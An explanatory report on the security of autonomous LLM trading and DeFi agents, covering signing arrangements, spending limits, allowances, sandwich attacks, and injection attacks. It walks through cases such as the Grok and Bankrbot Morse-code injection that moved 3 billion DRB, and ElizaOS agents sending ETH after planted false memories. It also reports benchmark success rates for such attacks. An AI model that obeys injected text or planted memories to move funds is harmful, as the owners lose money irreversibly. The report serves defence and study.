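# Security of autonomous trading and DeFi agents: rebalancing, arbitrage and cross-chain bridging

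## How an autonomous trading agent works, and what it trades on

An autonomous trading agent is software that decides on financial transactions and carries them out without a person approving each one. It might keep a portfolio at fixed proportions, move deposits to whichever lender pays the most interest, buy a token on one exchange to sell it at a higher price on another, or send assets between blockchains. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronised. On several blockchains, programs provide the services of exchanges and lenders, which are known as decentralised finance, or DeFi. An agent using DeFi can hold money directly and make payments without going through a bank or broker.

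### What counts as a trading agent

Vendors use the word "agent" for anything from an advice chatbot to a fund's trading system. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such software, defines the term more strictly. An autonomous financial agent must run on one or more large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) and meet four conditions: it keeps a lasting state that includes assets or the means to pay, it plans and executes transactions independently, nobody has to approve each transaction, and it interacts with outside systems such as blockchains, exchanges and other agents. This definition excludes chatbots that only advise and tools that prepare a trade but wait for their owner to confirm it.

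Mao and colleagues also leave out rule-based bots, which follow fixed code such as "buy whenever the price gap exceeds half a percent". The difference matters for security because an engineer can read a bot's code and list the conditions under which it will trade. An LLM agent takes in text as well as numbers, so a sentence on a web page can change what it does. Trades from both are handled the same way once they reach the market, so "trading agent" in the wider sense covers both, and much of the best evidence on what happens to automated trades comes from bots.

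The same survey defines four levels of autonomy. At Level 0 the software recommends and a person acts. At Level 1 it executes types of transaction that a person approved in advance, within strict limits, and a person decides on exceptions. At Level 2 it executes a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review its work periodically. At Level 3 people set only high-level goals and constraints. Mao and colleagues see the new kinds of risk at Levels 2 and 3.

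An administrator can shut down the server on which an agent runs, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. This is true even of a Level 3 agent, and giving the agent a crypto wallet does not change it, although sellers of "agentic wallets" often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The wallet lets the agent pay without an approval step, which a bank's or broker's programming interface can do just as well.

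### Wallets, contracts and pools

A wallet is an address on a blockchain together with a private key, a secret number used to sign transactions from that address. The network verifies the sender only by the signature, so anyone who has the key can spend the money, including an agent or a thief. Newer standards, which *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) surveys, separate the power to authorise a transaction from ownership of the key, so an owner can program a wallet to accept only certain transactions from an agent.

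A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs as written when someone calls it. The caller pays the network a fee, called gas. A contract can take tokens from a wallet only after the wallet's owner grants it an allowance, which is permission to take up to a set amount.

The contract a trading agent uses most often is a pool, which holds two tokens and sets a price from the ratio of its reserves. In a widely used design, such as version 2 of the exchange Uniswap, every trade must satisfy x · y = k, where x and y are the two reserves and k is a number that trades do not change (Öz, Mazorra and colleagues, 2025, *Cross-Chain Arbitrage*).

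Suppose a pool holds 300,000 USDC, a token that its issuer pegs to the dollar, and 100 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The price is then 3,000 USDC per ETH, and k is 30,000,000. If an agent pays in 3,000 USDC, the USDC reserve rises to 303,000, so the ETH reserve has to fall to 30,000,000 ÷ 303,000, or 99.0099, and the agent receives 0.9901 ETH. Leaving the pool's fee aside, the agent has paid about 3,030 USDC per ETH, and the pool's price is now about 3,060. For a trade ten times as large, it would have paid 3,300 per ETH. Traders call the gap between the starting price and the price paid slippage. An agent can compute in advance the slippage that its own trade causes, but not the slippage from other people's trades landing first, so it attaches a slippage limit, the minimum output it will accept. With a tolerance of half a percent, the limit here is 0.985 ETH, and if the pool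 would pay less, the contract cancels the trade.

### One trade from start to finish

Suppose an owner wants half of a portfolio in ETH and half in USDC. The price of ETH has dropped to 3,000 USDC, leaving 9 ETH (worth 27,000 USDC) and 33,000 USDC, so the agent should spend 3,000 USDC on ETH. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes how ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building such agents, handles this task. Providers put wallet balances, prices and past conversation into the model's prompt. The model then selects an Action, such as a token swap, and Evaluators later update the agent's stored memory. There are several more steps between selecting an action and updating memory, and a trade can go wrong at every one.

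1. Read. The agent collects its balances, the current price and perhaps some news. A price may be stale or false, and a web page may contain text that the model will take for an instruction.
2. Decide. The model, or the fixed code, settles on buying ETH with 3,000 USDC. It may misread a number, misunderstand the owner's aim or obey somebody else's text.
3. Build. Software turns the decision into a precise call: which contract, which tokens, how much, what minimum output. Contracts count USDC in millionths, so a misplaced decimal point can turn 3,000 into 3 or into the whole balance.
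4. Sign. The private key authorises the transaction. The signature covers whatever the transaction contains, including a transfer of everything to a stranger.
5. Wait. The signed transaction sits in a queue until a block, the next batch of ledger entries, includes it. The fee may be too low to get it in promptly, and on some chains other traders can read it and act first.
6. Execute. The contract runs against the ledger as it stands at that moment. The pool may have changed since the agent checked it, a problem that goes by the name of state drift, and a trade that fails on its slippage limit still costs gas.
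7. Record. The agent notes what it now holds. If it logs a failed purchase as a success, it starts the next round with ETH that it does not own.

The last step feeds the first, which is why a small bookkeeping error can outlive the trade that caused it.

### Ordering, borrowing and other chains

An industry now profits from the wait in step 5. On Ethereum, pending transactions are mostly public, and the party that assembles a block chooses their order. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing that order or inserting new transactions into it. Öz and colleagues regard two common forms, arbitrage between exchanges and the liquidation of bad loans, as generally good for markets, but they class the sandwich attack as harmful. In a sandwich attack on the example trade above, the attacker buys ETH with 3,000 USDC just before the agent does. The agent then gets 0.9707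 ETH instead of 0.9901, and the attacker sells straight afterwards for about 3,059 USDC, a gain of $59 before fees. The agent's limit of 0.985 ETH would have cancelled its purchase, and it would have lost only the gas fee.

Blockchains also let a user bundle several actions into one atomic transaction, in which either all of them take effect or all fail. An arbitrage bot can therefore buy in one pool and sell in another in a single transaction, so that if the sale would lose money, the purchase fails too. Atomicity also makes flash loans possible. These need no collateral, because the borrower must repay within the same transaction or the network undoes the loan. Almost anyone can therefore borrow a large sum for the length of one transaction. Someone who borrows 300,000 USDC and pays it into the pool above doubles one reserve and halves the other, which raises the quoted price from 3,000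 to 12,000. Any contract that reads its price from that pool at that moment gets the inflated figure. An oracle, a service that supplies prices and other outside facts to contracts and agents, has to withstand this kind of manipulation.

Ordinary DeFi loans are secured by collateral. For example, a borrower deposits 1 ETH worth 3,000 USDC and borrows 2,000 USDC. If the lending contract allows debt of up to 80% of the collateral's value, the loan becomes unsafe once ETH falls below 2,500 USDC. Anyone may then liquidate it by repaying debt on the borrower's behalf and taking collateral at a discount. If ETH drops below 2,000 USDC before anyone does so, the collateral no longer covers the loan and the lender has bad debt. An agent can therefore lose its collateral if the contract uses a wrong price, even when the market has not moved.

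Ethereum adds a block about every twelve seconds. Layer-2 chains such as Base and Arbitrum process transactions faster and more cheaply, then settle the results on Ethereum. Öz and colleagues note that these chains typically keep pending transactions private and let one operator, the sequencer, set their order, which makes it harder for outsiders to trade ahead of an agent. But users get only "soft" finality at first. A layer-2 transaction becomes fully final, meaning nobody can reverse it, only after settlement on Ethereum.

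ETH on Base cannot be spent on Ethereum until a bridge has moved it. A bridge typically locks an asset on one chain and releases or creates a matching asset on the other once it has evidence of the lock. The form of evidence varies by bridge. Trades across chains are not atomic, so an agent that buys on one chain to sell on another can complete the purchase and then find that the sale is no longer possible.

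### Where losses come from

An agent's owner can lose money because an attacker manipulates the agent, an attacker manipulates the market around it, the agent makes a mistake on its own, or something it relies on fails. It helps to consider these causes separately because a defence against one often does nothing about the others. Irreversible settlement makes all four worse.

An attacker can steer an agent through what it reads or remembers. Prompt injection is text written so that an LLM agent will treat it as an instruction, while memory injection plants false content in the agent's stored memory, where it affects later sessions. In both cases, the agent signs a valid transaction that pays the thief. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent card payment, but a blockchain network accepts the transaction because its signature is valid, and the owner has no central office to ask for a reversal.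 *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) lists irreversible and anonymous transactions among the reasons hackers prefer crypto exchanges as targets.

An attacker can exploit an agent by manipulating the market, without compromising the agent itself. In the sandwich attack above, the agent made the trade its owner wanted, but at a price the attacker had manipulated. Stock exchanges have procedures for cancelling trades at plainly erroneous prices, but a pool has none, so the agent's protection has to be in place before it signs the transaction.

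The fullest record of agents' own errors comes from DX Terminal Pro, a deployment of February and March 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 user-funded vaults, in each of which an LLM agent traded real ETH in a market of twelve memecoins (tokens with little behind them but attention) on Base. A companion paper from the same laboratory, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), concludes that many expensive failures came not only from the model but also from the user controls, the prompts, memory handling and the checks on proposed actions. The builders were studying their own product, but this conclusion faults parts they designed themselves. Over 21 days the system called its models 7.5 million times, an average of about a hundred calls per vault per day, or one every fourteen minutes. Each call is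 another chance for a persistent mistake to become a final transaction, so an owner who checks only once each evening will discover it late.

An agent can lose money without making a mistake if something it relies on fails. A bridge can lose the assets it had locked, an oracle can publish a wrong price, a lending contract can have a bug, or a dollar token can slip from its peg. If a thief withdraws the assets locked in a bridge, the withdrawal can't be reversed, and the agent is left holding unbacked tokens.

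### How many agents there are, and how much they control

Nobody has published an audited total of the money that trading agents manage. The largest disclosed sum is over $250 million, held in agent accounts at the stockbroker Robinhood. Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, gave investors that figure on October 27, according to the Chinese-language record of the call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). On September 29, Robinhood had announced in *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket* (2026) that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents since May, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. If the number of accounts had barely grown between the two dates, they held at most about $1,700 each. Together they held about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform.

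These figures come from a company describing a product it sells, though a listed company is legally responsible for what it tells investors. The larger problem is that they count accounts that are not only for crypto and whose money is held by a broker. An agent can reach only the funds in its dedicated account. For the agents that Robinhood is building into its own app, approval of each trade is on by default, and an account left on that setting fails the third of Mao and colleagues' conditions.

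Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, opened a similar service on June 11, 2026, with spending limits that owners set. *Grok Dominates Coinbase's AI Trading with a 60% Share* (Daodu, 2026) reports that in one week of September, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok accounted for about 60% of agent trading there, customers' own command-line tools for 22% and Anthropic's Claude for 13%. Coinbase has published percentages but not the amounts traded. OKX, Binance and Bybit also have agent features, according to Ang.

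The documented sums in DeFi itself are far smaller. Yu and colleagues started from more than 1,900 AI-tagged crypto projects, found 1,035 that presented themselves as AI investment or trading agents for DeFi, and examined ten prominent ones. Only three actively traded pooled funds; two followed passive strategies, and five gave advice or ran simulations. Five of the ten had public figures for assets under management, totaling about $7.1 million on November 30, 2025. Giza managed nearly all of this, with $6.9 million spread over some 30,000 agents, or roughly $230 each. The sample is small, deliberately chosen and a year old. Yu and colleagues work at a crypto investment firm and a blockchain developer, which would give them more reason to overstate the field's size than to understate it. They also could not establish whether any of the four projects with public wallets traded autonomously,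 because a blockchain records a wallet's transactions but not whether a person initiated them.

Much bigger numbers circulate, but most of them don't measure trading. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base through x402, a protocol with which software pays for online services, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Over 87% were for less than ten cents. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) counts 136.7 million x402 payments totaling $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents. These payments buy data and computing time, so they are not trades. Registrations under ERC-8004, a standard for giving agents an identity on a blockchain, are an even weaker measure of trading. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counts about 173,000 on three chains up to May 13, 2026, but its percentages imply that only about 98,000 had a valid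 registration file, and a valid file does not show that an agent has any money.

Some figures come only from sources with a commercial interest. *Securing the Agent Economy*, a slide deck by Wang that pitches a trading platform to investors, puts the assets that DeFi agents manage at over $1 billion, growing tenfold a year, and the peak value of agent tokens at over $47 billion, all without giving a source. Token values are also a poor guide to the assets agents control. The token of ai16z, the best-known ElizaOS agent, peaked at $2.7 billion, but its treasury never held more than $23 million in Yu and colleagues' data.

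Rule-based trading was recorded on a larger scale well before LLM agents. Öz and colleagues identified 242,535 arbitrages between blockchains in the year to August 2024, with a volume of $868.64 million. Trades typically settled in nine seconds when the trader held funds on both chains. There is much less research on LLM agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports dozens of DeFi trading agents in production and finds virtually no formal analysis of their security or how they fail.

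## Giving the agent keys and spending limits

How an agent signs transactions largely determines how much it can lose, and the owner chooses the signing method before the first trade. The portfolio in the earlier example holds 33,000 USDC and 9 ETH worth another 27,000. If someone plants a sentence on a web page that leads the agent to try to send everything to a stranger, whether the money leaves depends on which controls apply before the transfer gets a valid signature.

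### Ways to let an agent sign

If the agent holds the raw private key, nothing limits what it can spend. It can empty the wallet in two transactions, and Mao and colleagues warn that an attacker can also prompt it into revealing the key. A leaked key is worse than one bad payment because the thief can keep spending after the owner switches the agent off. Nobody can cancel a key, so the owner has to move whatever is left to a new address. The advantage of giving the agent the key is speed. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, which documents a large wallet maker's product for agents, owners who supply their own seed phrase (the words from which a wallet derives its keys) get results immediately, but the product's spending policies don't cover them.

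A separate signing service keeps the key on another machine and signs or refuses each request from the agent. Coinbase runs its Agentic Wallet this way, and the keys never leave its infrastructure. A misled agent can't leak a key it has never had, but it can still request anything the rules allow, and a service without rules will sign a transfer of all 33,000 USDC. An unofficial copy of Coinbase's *Developer-controlled wallets built for agents and bots* gives a response time of about 200 milliseconds. This delay matters little on a chain with twelve-second blocks, but it matters a lot for a bot racing others for the same price gap.

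Many services also put the key in protected hardware. This can be a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key, or a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor, which MetaMask uses for its server wallet. Such hardware protects against copying the key, but a thief who can submit requests doesn't need to copy it. In October 2026, intruders at the crypto exchange Binance found a deployment token, a credential for installing software on the company's servers. They used it to push through the transactions that took $6.34 billion, according to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, which describes Binance's own report. No trading agent was involved, but an agent's key can also be misused without being copied.

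The delay comes mostly from the checks around the hardware. MetaMask's server wallet may simulate a transaction, scan it for threats and compare it with the owner's policies before signing. If a check fails, the job waits until the owner approves it by phone or email. A monthly rebalancing can wait for that, but a cross-chain arbitrage probably can't, since the ones described earlier typically settled in nine seconds.

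A smart-contract wallet can keep signing fast. It holds the money in a contract whose code decides which signatures to accept for which purposes. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key that works only within set limits. Abba Baba, a small vendor of agent software, limits which contract functions its session keys can call, expires the keys after an hour and sets a budget for gas. It considers a session key without the time limit and gas budget only "a hot wallet with extra steps" (a hot wallet's key sits on a connected machine). The agent signs locally without waiting for anyone, though the wallet's checks run on the blockchain and use extra gas. A thief who steals the key can use it for at most an hour. During that hour, a misled agent can still call any permitted function, for instance to buy a worthless token on a permitted exchange. The gas budget doesn't prevent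 this because it limits fees, not the amount of tokens moved.

A multi-signature wallet requires several keys, such as two out of three, for each transaction, so an agent that holds one key can only propose transactions. This gives the best protection against a misled agent but is usually the slowest option, because someone has to review the proposal. If a person approves every trade, the agent no longer meets Mao and colleagues' definition of autonomy, so owners may prefer to require a second signature only above a certain amount. A second program can co-sign faster, but if it reads the same false price as the agent, it will make the same mistake. People can also make mistakes. Drift, a derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million in twelve minutes on April 1, 2026. According to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, attackers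 caused the loss through deception rather than faulty code, having posed as a quantitative trading firm and built relationships with Drift's contributors.

### Limits that the model cannot talk its way past

All of these arrangements except the raw key allow for rules, but how well the rules hold depends on where they are enforced. A cap written in the agent's prompt, such as "never send more than $500", holds only if the model follows it under every input, including hostile ones. Sherlock's *Agentic AI Security Risks in Web3* (2026), from a firm that sells security reviews, argues for enforcing caps in the signing layer. It gives the example of an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which sent a stranger on X a huge amount of the LOBSTAR token after the stranger asked for 4 SOL, Solana's currency. Press reports treated the transfer as an accident rather than an attack, and a hard cap would have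 limited it.

Solana's *Wallet policies* recommends capping spending both per transaction and per day. The transaction cap catches slips such as a misplaced decimal point, and the daily cap stops a thief from getting around the transaction cap with a hundred small transfers. On that platform the day ends at midnight UTC, so with a daily cap of 500 USDC a thief could take 500 just before midnight and another 500 just after. The platform also counts each token separately, so a wallet holding three tokens can lose a full daily allotment of each. MetaMask and several others use a rolling 24-hour window, which prevents the double withdrawal around midnight.

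MetaMask's *Outflow policy* explains that if an agent swaps 10 USDC for ETH and then the ETH for DAI, another dollar token, the wallet counts $20 of outflow, although the owner still has about $10. A spending limit on outflow therefore measures turnover. An agent that makes ten trades of 3,000 USDC a day needs a daily limit of $30,000, and anyone who takes control of it can send away half of the $60,000 portfolio without exceeding that limit. A list of permitted recipients protects such an agent better than a cap, because legitimate trading almost never requires sending funds to a new address.

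These lists have gaps. On Uniswap, the caller of a swap chooses the address that receives the output, so an agent limited to a permitted exchange can still send tokens to a stranger. Circle, which issues USDC, warns of a similar problem in its agent wallets. Its list of permitted contracts covers only the contract that the agent calls. To grant an allowance, the agent calls the token's contract and names the party that may take the tokens. An owner who permits the USDC contract therefore permits allowances to anyone, unless a separate rule restricts recipients.

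On an exchange account, the agent places orders instead of signing blockchain transactions. Coinbase values an order when it is submitted and excludes fees, so a market order can cost more than the amount counted against the spending limit. The limits also don't apply to closing a position, exits attached to an order, or conversions and transfers between the owner's portfolios. Exempting exits is sensible because a cap that blocked a sale in a falling market could cost more than it saved, but it also lets a misled agent sell everything at a bad time.

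Spending limits are of little use if the agent can raise them. Cobo, a custody firm, fixes the limits once the owner has activated the agent's mandate for a task. Coinbase requires the access key to have a separate permission for changing wallet policies. Circle emails a one-time code that must be entered before it accepts a change. This works only if the agent can't read the mailbox, and many people give an assistant access to their email before they let it handle money.

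### Why an unlimited allowance outlives its trade

Suppose the agent buys ETH with 3,000 of its 33,000 USDC. Trading software often requests an unlimited allowance for the exchange's contract, so that the user pays gas for the approval only once. After the trade, the wallet still has 30,000 USDC, and the exchange's contract still has permission to take it.

Six months later, somebody finds a bug in the exchange's contract, or whoever controls its upgrades replaces the code. The contract can now take the 30,000 USDC and anything the owner has deposited since. Nobody needs to sign anything new, and the agent doesn't have to be running. If the agent had granted an allowance of exactly 3,000 USDC, the trade would have used up the allowance.

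Circle counts an allowance at its full amount when the agent requests it, so an unlimited one exceeds any cap. But Circle also says that its policies don't revoke existing allowances, and that a spender can use those outside Circle without any check. Most emergency measures don't revoke them either. Cancelling the agent's access key or letting its session key expire stops new requests, but an old allowance stays valid until a transaction from the wallet sets it to zero.

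Exact allowances require an extra approval for every trade. MetaMask reduces this overhead on some chains by combining the approval and the trade in one atomic transaction. The Permit2 contract accepts a signed message instead of an approval transaction, but MetaMask doesn't yet count these signatures towards its outflow limit. An agent could therefore sign away more than the limit allows.

The Binance theft involved a far broader kind of standing permission. EIP-7702 lets an ordinary Ethereum account delegate itself to a contract's code. Onchain Diary traced a transaction carrying 50 signed delegations, one of which put a Binance wallet under the attackers' code. Four minutes later, a single call took 167,464 ETH and about 1.6 billion USDT, a dollar token, from that wallet. A policy has to specify which code may receive a delegation. It can't refuse all delegations, because MetaMask uses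 the same feature to let agents pay gas out of their token balance.

### Grok and Bankrbot

The best-documented theft through an agent's spending authority took place on May 4, 2026, and did not involve a stolen key. The service Bankr runs a bot, Bankrbot, that carries out crypto transactions people request in ordinary language, including in posts on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. The chatbot Grok posts from its own X account, so it had a wallet too, although no one at its maker, xAI, administered the wallet.

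The wallet earned trading fees from a token called DRB, short for DebtReliefBot. In 2025 Bankr had stopped its bot from answering Grok to protect those fees, and the wallet went on to collect more than $600,000 in further fees, as Bankless reported. A later rewrite of Bankr's agent left out that restriction.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack. Someone posted a message in Morse code on X and got Grok to decode it. Grok's public reply contained the plain text, which was an instruction to Bankrbot to send tokens. Bankrbot treated this as an order from the owner of Grok's wallet and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address on Base. The original post was gone before CryptoSlate could examine it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes only a crafted reply and lists Morse code among the techniques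 that attackers commonly use.

Grok answered a user, as it routinely does, and Bankrbot obeyed because the reply came from the account that controlled the wallet. Bankr's system could verify which account had posted the text, but not whether anyone responsible for that account wanted the payment. When a human customer posts a payment request, they nearly always want the payment. But a chatbot that repeats what strangers give it will publish almost anything, and Bankr had made each of Grok's posts a potential payment order.

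Holding a Bankr Club Membership token gave a wallet wider powers to transfer funds, but accounts conflict on how Grok's wallet got one. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found the token already there. According to BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker sent it. The second version implies a worse design, because a blockchain wallet can't decline a token, so any outsider could have expanded what the wallet was able to do without its owner's consent.

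Estimates of the sum also vary. BeInCrypto puts the loss at roughly $150,000 in one place and the tokens' value at nearly $174,000 in another. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database about $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated summary, gives two different ranges. Some of this variation is unavoidable because the token is thinly traded. Multiplying three billion tokens by the last price overstates what a seller could get, since a sale that large pushes the price down.

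The attacker moved the funds to a second wallet and sold them quickly. Bankr's developer later announced that 80% had come back, which leaves $30,000 to $40,000 missing, based on the estimates above. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker was keeping some as an informal bounty for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, calls it theft and says the attacker offered the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. Whichever account is right, an agent's owner can't count on getting stolen funds back.

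Bankr has since restored and strengthened its block on Grok, and account owners can turn off commands from X replies. An optional switch does little for a wallet that nobody manages, so the default settings matter more. As of August 2026, Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. Those limits would have kept the first day's loss to about 0.3% of what the attacker took, based on BeInCrypto's higher valuation.

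### Plug-ins that inherit the agent's access

Owners often extend an agent with third-party "skills", packages of instructions and code for new tasks. Sherlock notes that a skill often runs with the agent's own access to files and the network. It reports that researchers found 824 malicious skills in early 2026 on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, and that many posed as crypto trading or automation tools. Sherlock doesn't name the researchers or say how many skills they examined, so readers can't work out what share were malicious. The figure also doesn't show how many people installed a malicious skill or lost money.

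What a malicious skill can take depends on how the agent signs transactions. MetaMask tells owners who bring their own seed phrase to put it in an environment variable, which programs started by the agent normally inherit. A malicious skill could read the phrase and send it out. The server wallet keeps no key on the machine, but the login session is stored in a file. The file's restricted permissions keep out other users of the computer, but not other programs running under the same user, so a malicious skill could try to submit requests in the agent's name, within any policies the owner has set. It could also feed the agent a false price or leave behind a memory injection that persists after the skill is removed.

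Honest providers have made this way of installing software normal. When Coinbase launched its service for agents in June 2026, it told customers to paste in a line directing their agent to a web address for instructions on installing the tools. An impostor would need only a convincing address to do the same. Sherlock advises keeping the agent that reads web pages and messages separate from the one that can move funds. This separation would also confine most new skills to an agent without a wallet.

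### What current wallets enforce by default

Providers list many controls, and an owner has to find out which are on by default. The table is based on the providers' own documentation.

| Wallet or account | What applies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Circle agent wallet | 100 USDC a month where the owner has set no other limit | Contracts and recipients, until the owner lists them; the caps cover only USDC and its euro counterpart |
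| MetaMask server wallet, Guard Mode | Threat scanning, lists of permitted networks, addresses and recipients, and a 24-hour limit that the owner chooses | Signed permissions such as Permit2 don't count towards the limit |
| MetaMask server wallet, Beast Mode | Threat scanning, with approval for malicious or risky transactions | No lists and no 24-hour limit |
| Coinbase account linked to an agent | Only the portfolios and the read or write access that the owner approved | Spend limits leave out exits, conversions and internal transfers |
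| Coinbase payment tools | Payments only to services that use x402; the agent cannot change its limits | Which of those services it pays |
| Bankr wallet | $500 per transaction and per 24 hours | Recipients and direct contract calls, until the owner restricts them |

Circle's default limit is the strictest in the table, and it is too strict for trading because the 3,000 USDC purchase would use up two and a half years of it. Anyone who trades has to replace it, so the wallet's safety depends on the limit the owner sets. MetaMask handles changes more carefully. In MetaMask's *Trading modes*, switching to the looser Beast Mode requires the owner's approval, while switching back takes effect at once. Guard Mode applies if an automated setup doesn't specify a mode. The choice at first setup is less secure, because it relies on the model following an instruction in the documentation to ask the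 user which mode to pass.

Coinbase's rules depend on the product. At the June launch, Coinbase was still promising limits on trade size and spending, which its documentation now describes. Its developer reference page *SpendControls* lists caps on single payments and total spending, along with permitted networks, assets and payees, all optional.

"Denied by default" can also mislead, because a wallet may have no policy to apply. Coinbase rejects any request that matches none of a policy's rules, and a 2025 preview of documentation from Privy, another wallet provider, describes the same behavior. But Remote OpenClaw's *Wallet Policy Generator*, a third-party tool that isn't authoritative on Privy's current product, warns that new Privy wallets have no policy and permit everything until someone attaches one. An owner can test any wallet by having the agent request a tiny payment to an unlisted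 address, which should fail.

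## Protecting the agent's instructions, memory and record of its holdings

A spending limit caps how much an agent can send, but the agent still decides what to do based on the text in its prompt. That text includes the owner's instructions, notes from earlier sessions, a record of what the wallet holds, and a lot of text written by strangers. An attacker who can change any of it may be able to change the agent's trades. The record of holdings can also be wrong even without an attack.

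### Text that strangers can write

| Text | Who can write it | Why a trading agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Token names and descriptions | Anyone who creates a token | To list what a wallet or pool holds |
| Social posts and replies | Anyone with an account | To gauge opinion or answer users |
| News | Anyone whose page or post the feed picks up | To react to events |
| Governance proposals | Often anyone with enough of a protocol's token | To vote, or to anticipate a change in a lender's rules |
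| Documentation | Whoever can edit the website | To learn how to call a contract or install a tool |
| Tool outputs | The tool's operator, and the author of anything the tool fetches | To get prices, balances and search results |
| Messages from other agents | Those agents' owners, and anyone who has misled the agents | To negotiate or buy services |

Mao and colleagues list token names, contract descriptions and transaction memos among the places where an attacker can put instructions. Token names are the hardest to avoid because a wallet can't block incoming tokens. A stranger can therefore add text to an agent's list of holdings by sending a token, even if the agent never reads the news.

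An agent about to buy ETH with 3,000 USDC might first search for news about ETH. Its software pastes the results into the model's prompt, next to the owner's instructions and the balances. One page contains a sentence telling the agent to send the purchased ETH to a certain address. The model can distinguish that sentence from the owner's instructions only by its wording, position and labels. If the model complies, it enters the address as the recipient, and ordinary software then builds and signs a valid transaction. Unless the owner has added a check, no later step verifies where the address came from.

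In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) connected an agent built on ElizaOS to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then replied to one of its posts with a request for 0.001 ETH. The agent sent the ETH, first on a test network and then with real money on Ethereum itself. ElizaOS keeps private keys out of the model's reach, but that did not prevent the transfer. Bankrbot's transfer from Grok's wallet was a similar failure, in which the instruction came from another chatbot's post.

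Patlan and colleagues then marked text from X as data and told the model not to follow instructions inside it, which stopped the attack. But when the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, the agent's history contained a similar payment, and none of the prompt-based defences they tried on X, including this one, blocked the attacker's request.

An attacker can manipulate an agent more directly by editing its owner's instructions. *TradeTrap* (2025) altered the prompts of stock-trading agents without changing their market data. In one test, an agent free to plan its own steps went from 47 trades to 391. An agent with a fixed sequence of steps traded about as often as before but performed worse. A fixed sequence therefore limits extra trading but doesn't stop tampering from hurting performance, so the instruction file needs its own protection. At a minimum, the agent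 shouldn't be able to write to it.

### Memories that carry over to later sessions

The ElizaOS agent kept its conversation history in one database, shared across sessions, users and platforms, and drew on it in later prompts. Patlan and colleagues sent the agent a Discord message that contained false conversation history along with an ordinary question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When someone later asked the same agent on X to send ETH, it sent the ETH to the attacker's address. That user had no reason to look at Discord. Restarting the agent wouldn't have removed the false history, because the database survives a restart.

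An attacker can also write to the database directly. Patlan and colleagues redirected a transfer this way on a test network for another blockchain, Cosmos. This attack requires access to the database's storage, which is harder to get, though many operators keep the database with online services.

To measure how often planted memories work, the same team built the benchmark CrAIBench. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks, covering transfers and bridging, trading, and governance votes and collectibles. The table gives the share of attacks on trading tasks that achieved the attacker's goal. "Outside text" means an instruction in data the agent fetched.

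| Model | Outside text, ordinary prompt | Planted memory, ordinary prompt | Planted memory, security prompt | Planted memory, confirmation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 95% | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 96% | 74% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 79% | 64% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.8% | 74% | 57% | 36% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the most capable of the four, ignored almost every instruction in outside text but acted on about three quarters of the planted memories. Its training seems not to have extended that resistance to its own memory. The benchmark puts the false memory directly into the prompt, so these figures measure how often a model acts on a planted memory once it has retrieved one, not how often an outside attacker would manage to plant it.

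The security prompt warned the model about risky content in its memory, which helped somewhat with three of the models and hardly at all with GPT-4o-mini. The confirmation prompt told the model to get the user's approval before any transaction. Its results look better, but partly because some agents stopped completing their tasks. With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed 68 of 78 trading tasks under the ordinary prompt and only 11 under the confirmation prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a smaller drop, from 74 to 61.

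Retraining the model worked much better than prompt-based defences, which stopped only about 30% of 121 test attacks. Patlan and colleagues took Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, and trained it further on 3,000 harmless tasks and 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories added. This cut the attacks' success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%. The agent did its real job despite the attack in 85.1% of cases, up from 44.6%. However, all of these tasks were single-step, and the training examples contained the same kind of attack as the test. A rebalancing that reads prices, makes several trades and checks the result is harder to protect, and an owner who rents a closed model may not be able to retrain it.

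### Results on newer models

The four models tested in CrAIBench are now old. The 2026 studies of planted memories test newer models, but in email, office and banking assistants rather than agents with crypto wallets.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one piece of hostile text in something the agent read, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. With the model GPT-5.6-Luna, the attacker's goal was achieved in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. When another model had refined the text in advance, the range was 30% to 71%. The ranking of the memory systems isn't stable. Letta went from 51% in the refined test to zero when its memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, while Memora still reached 45% under those conditions.

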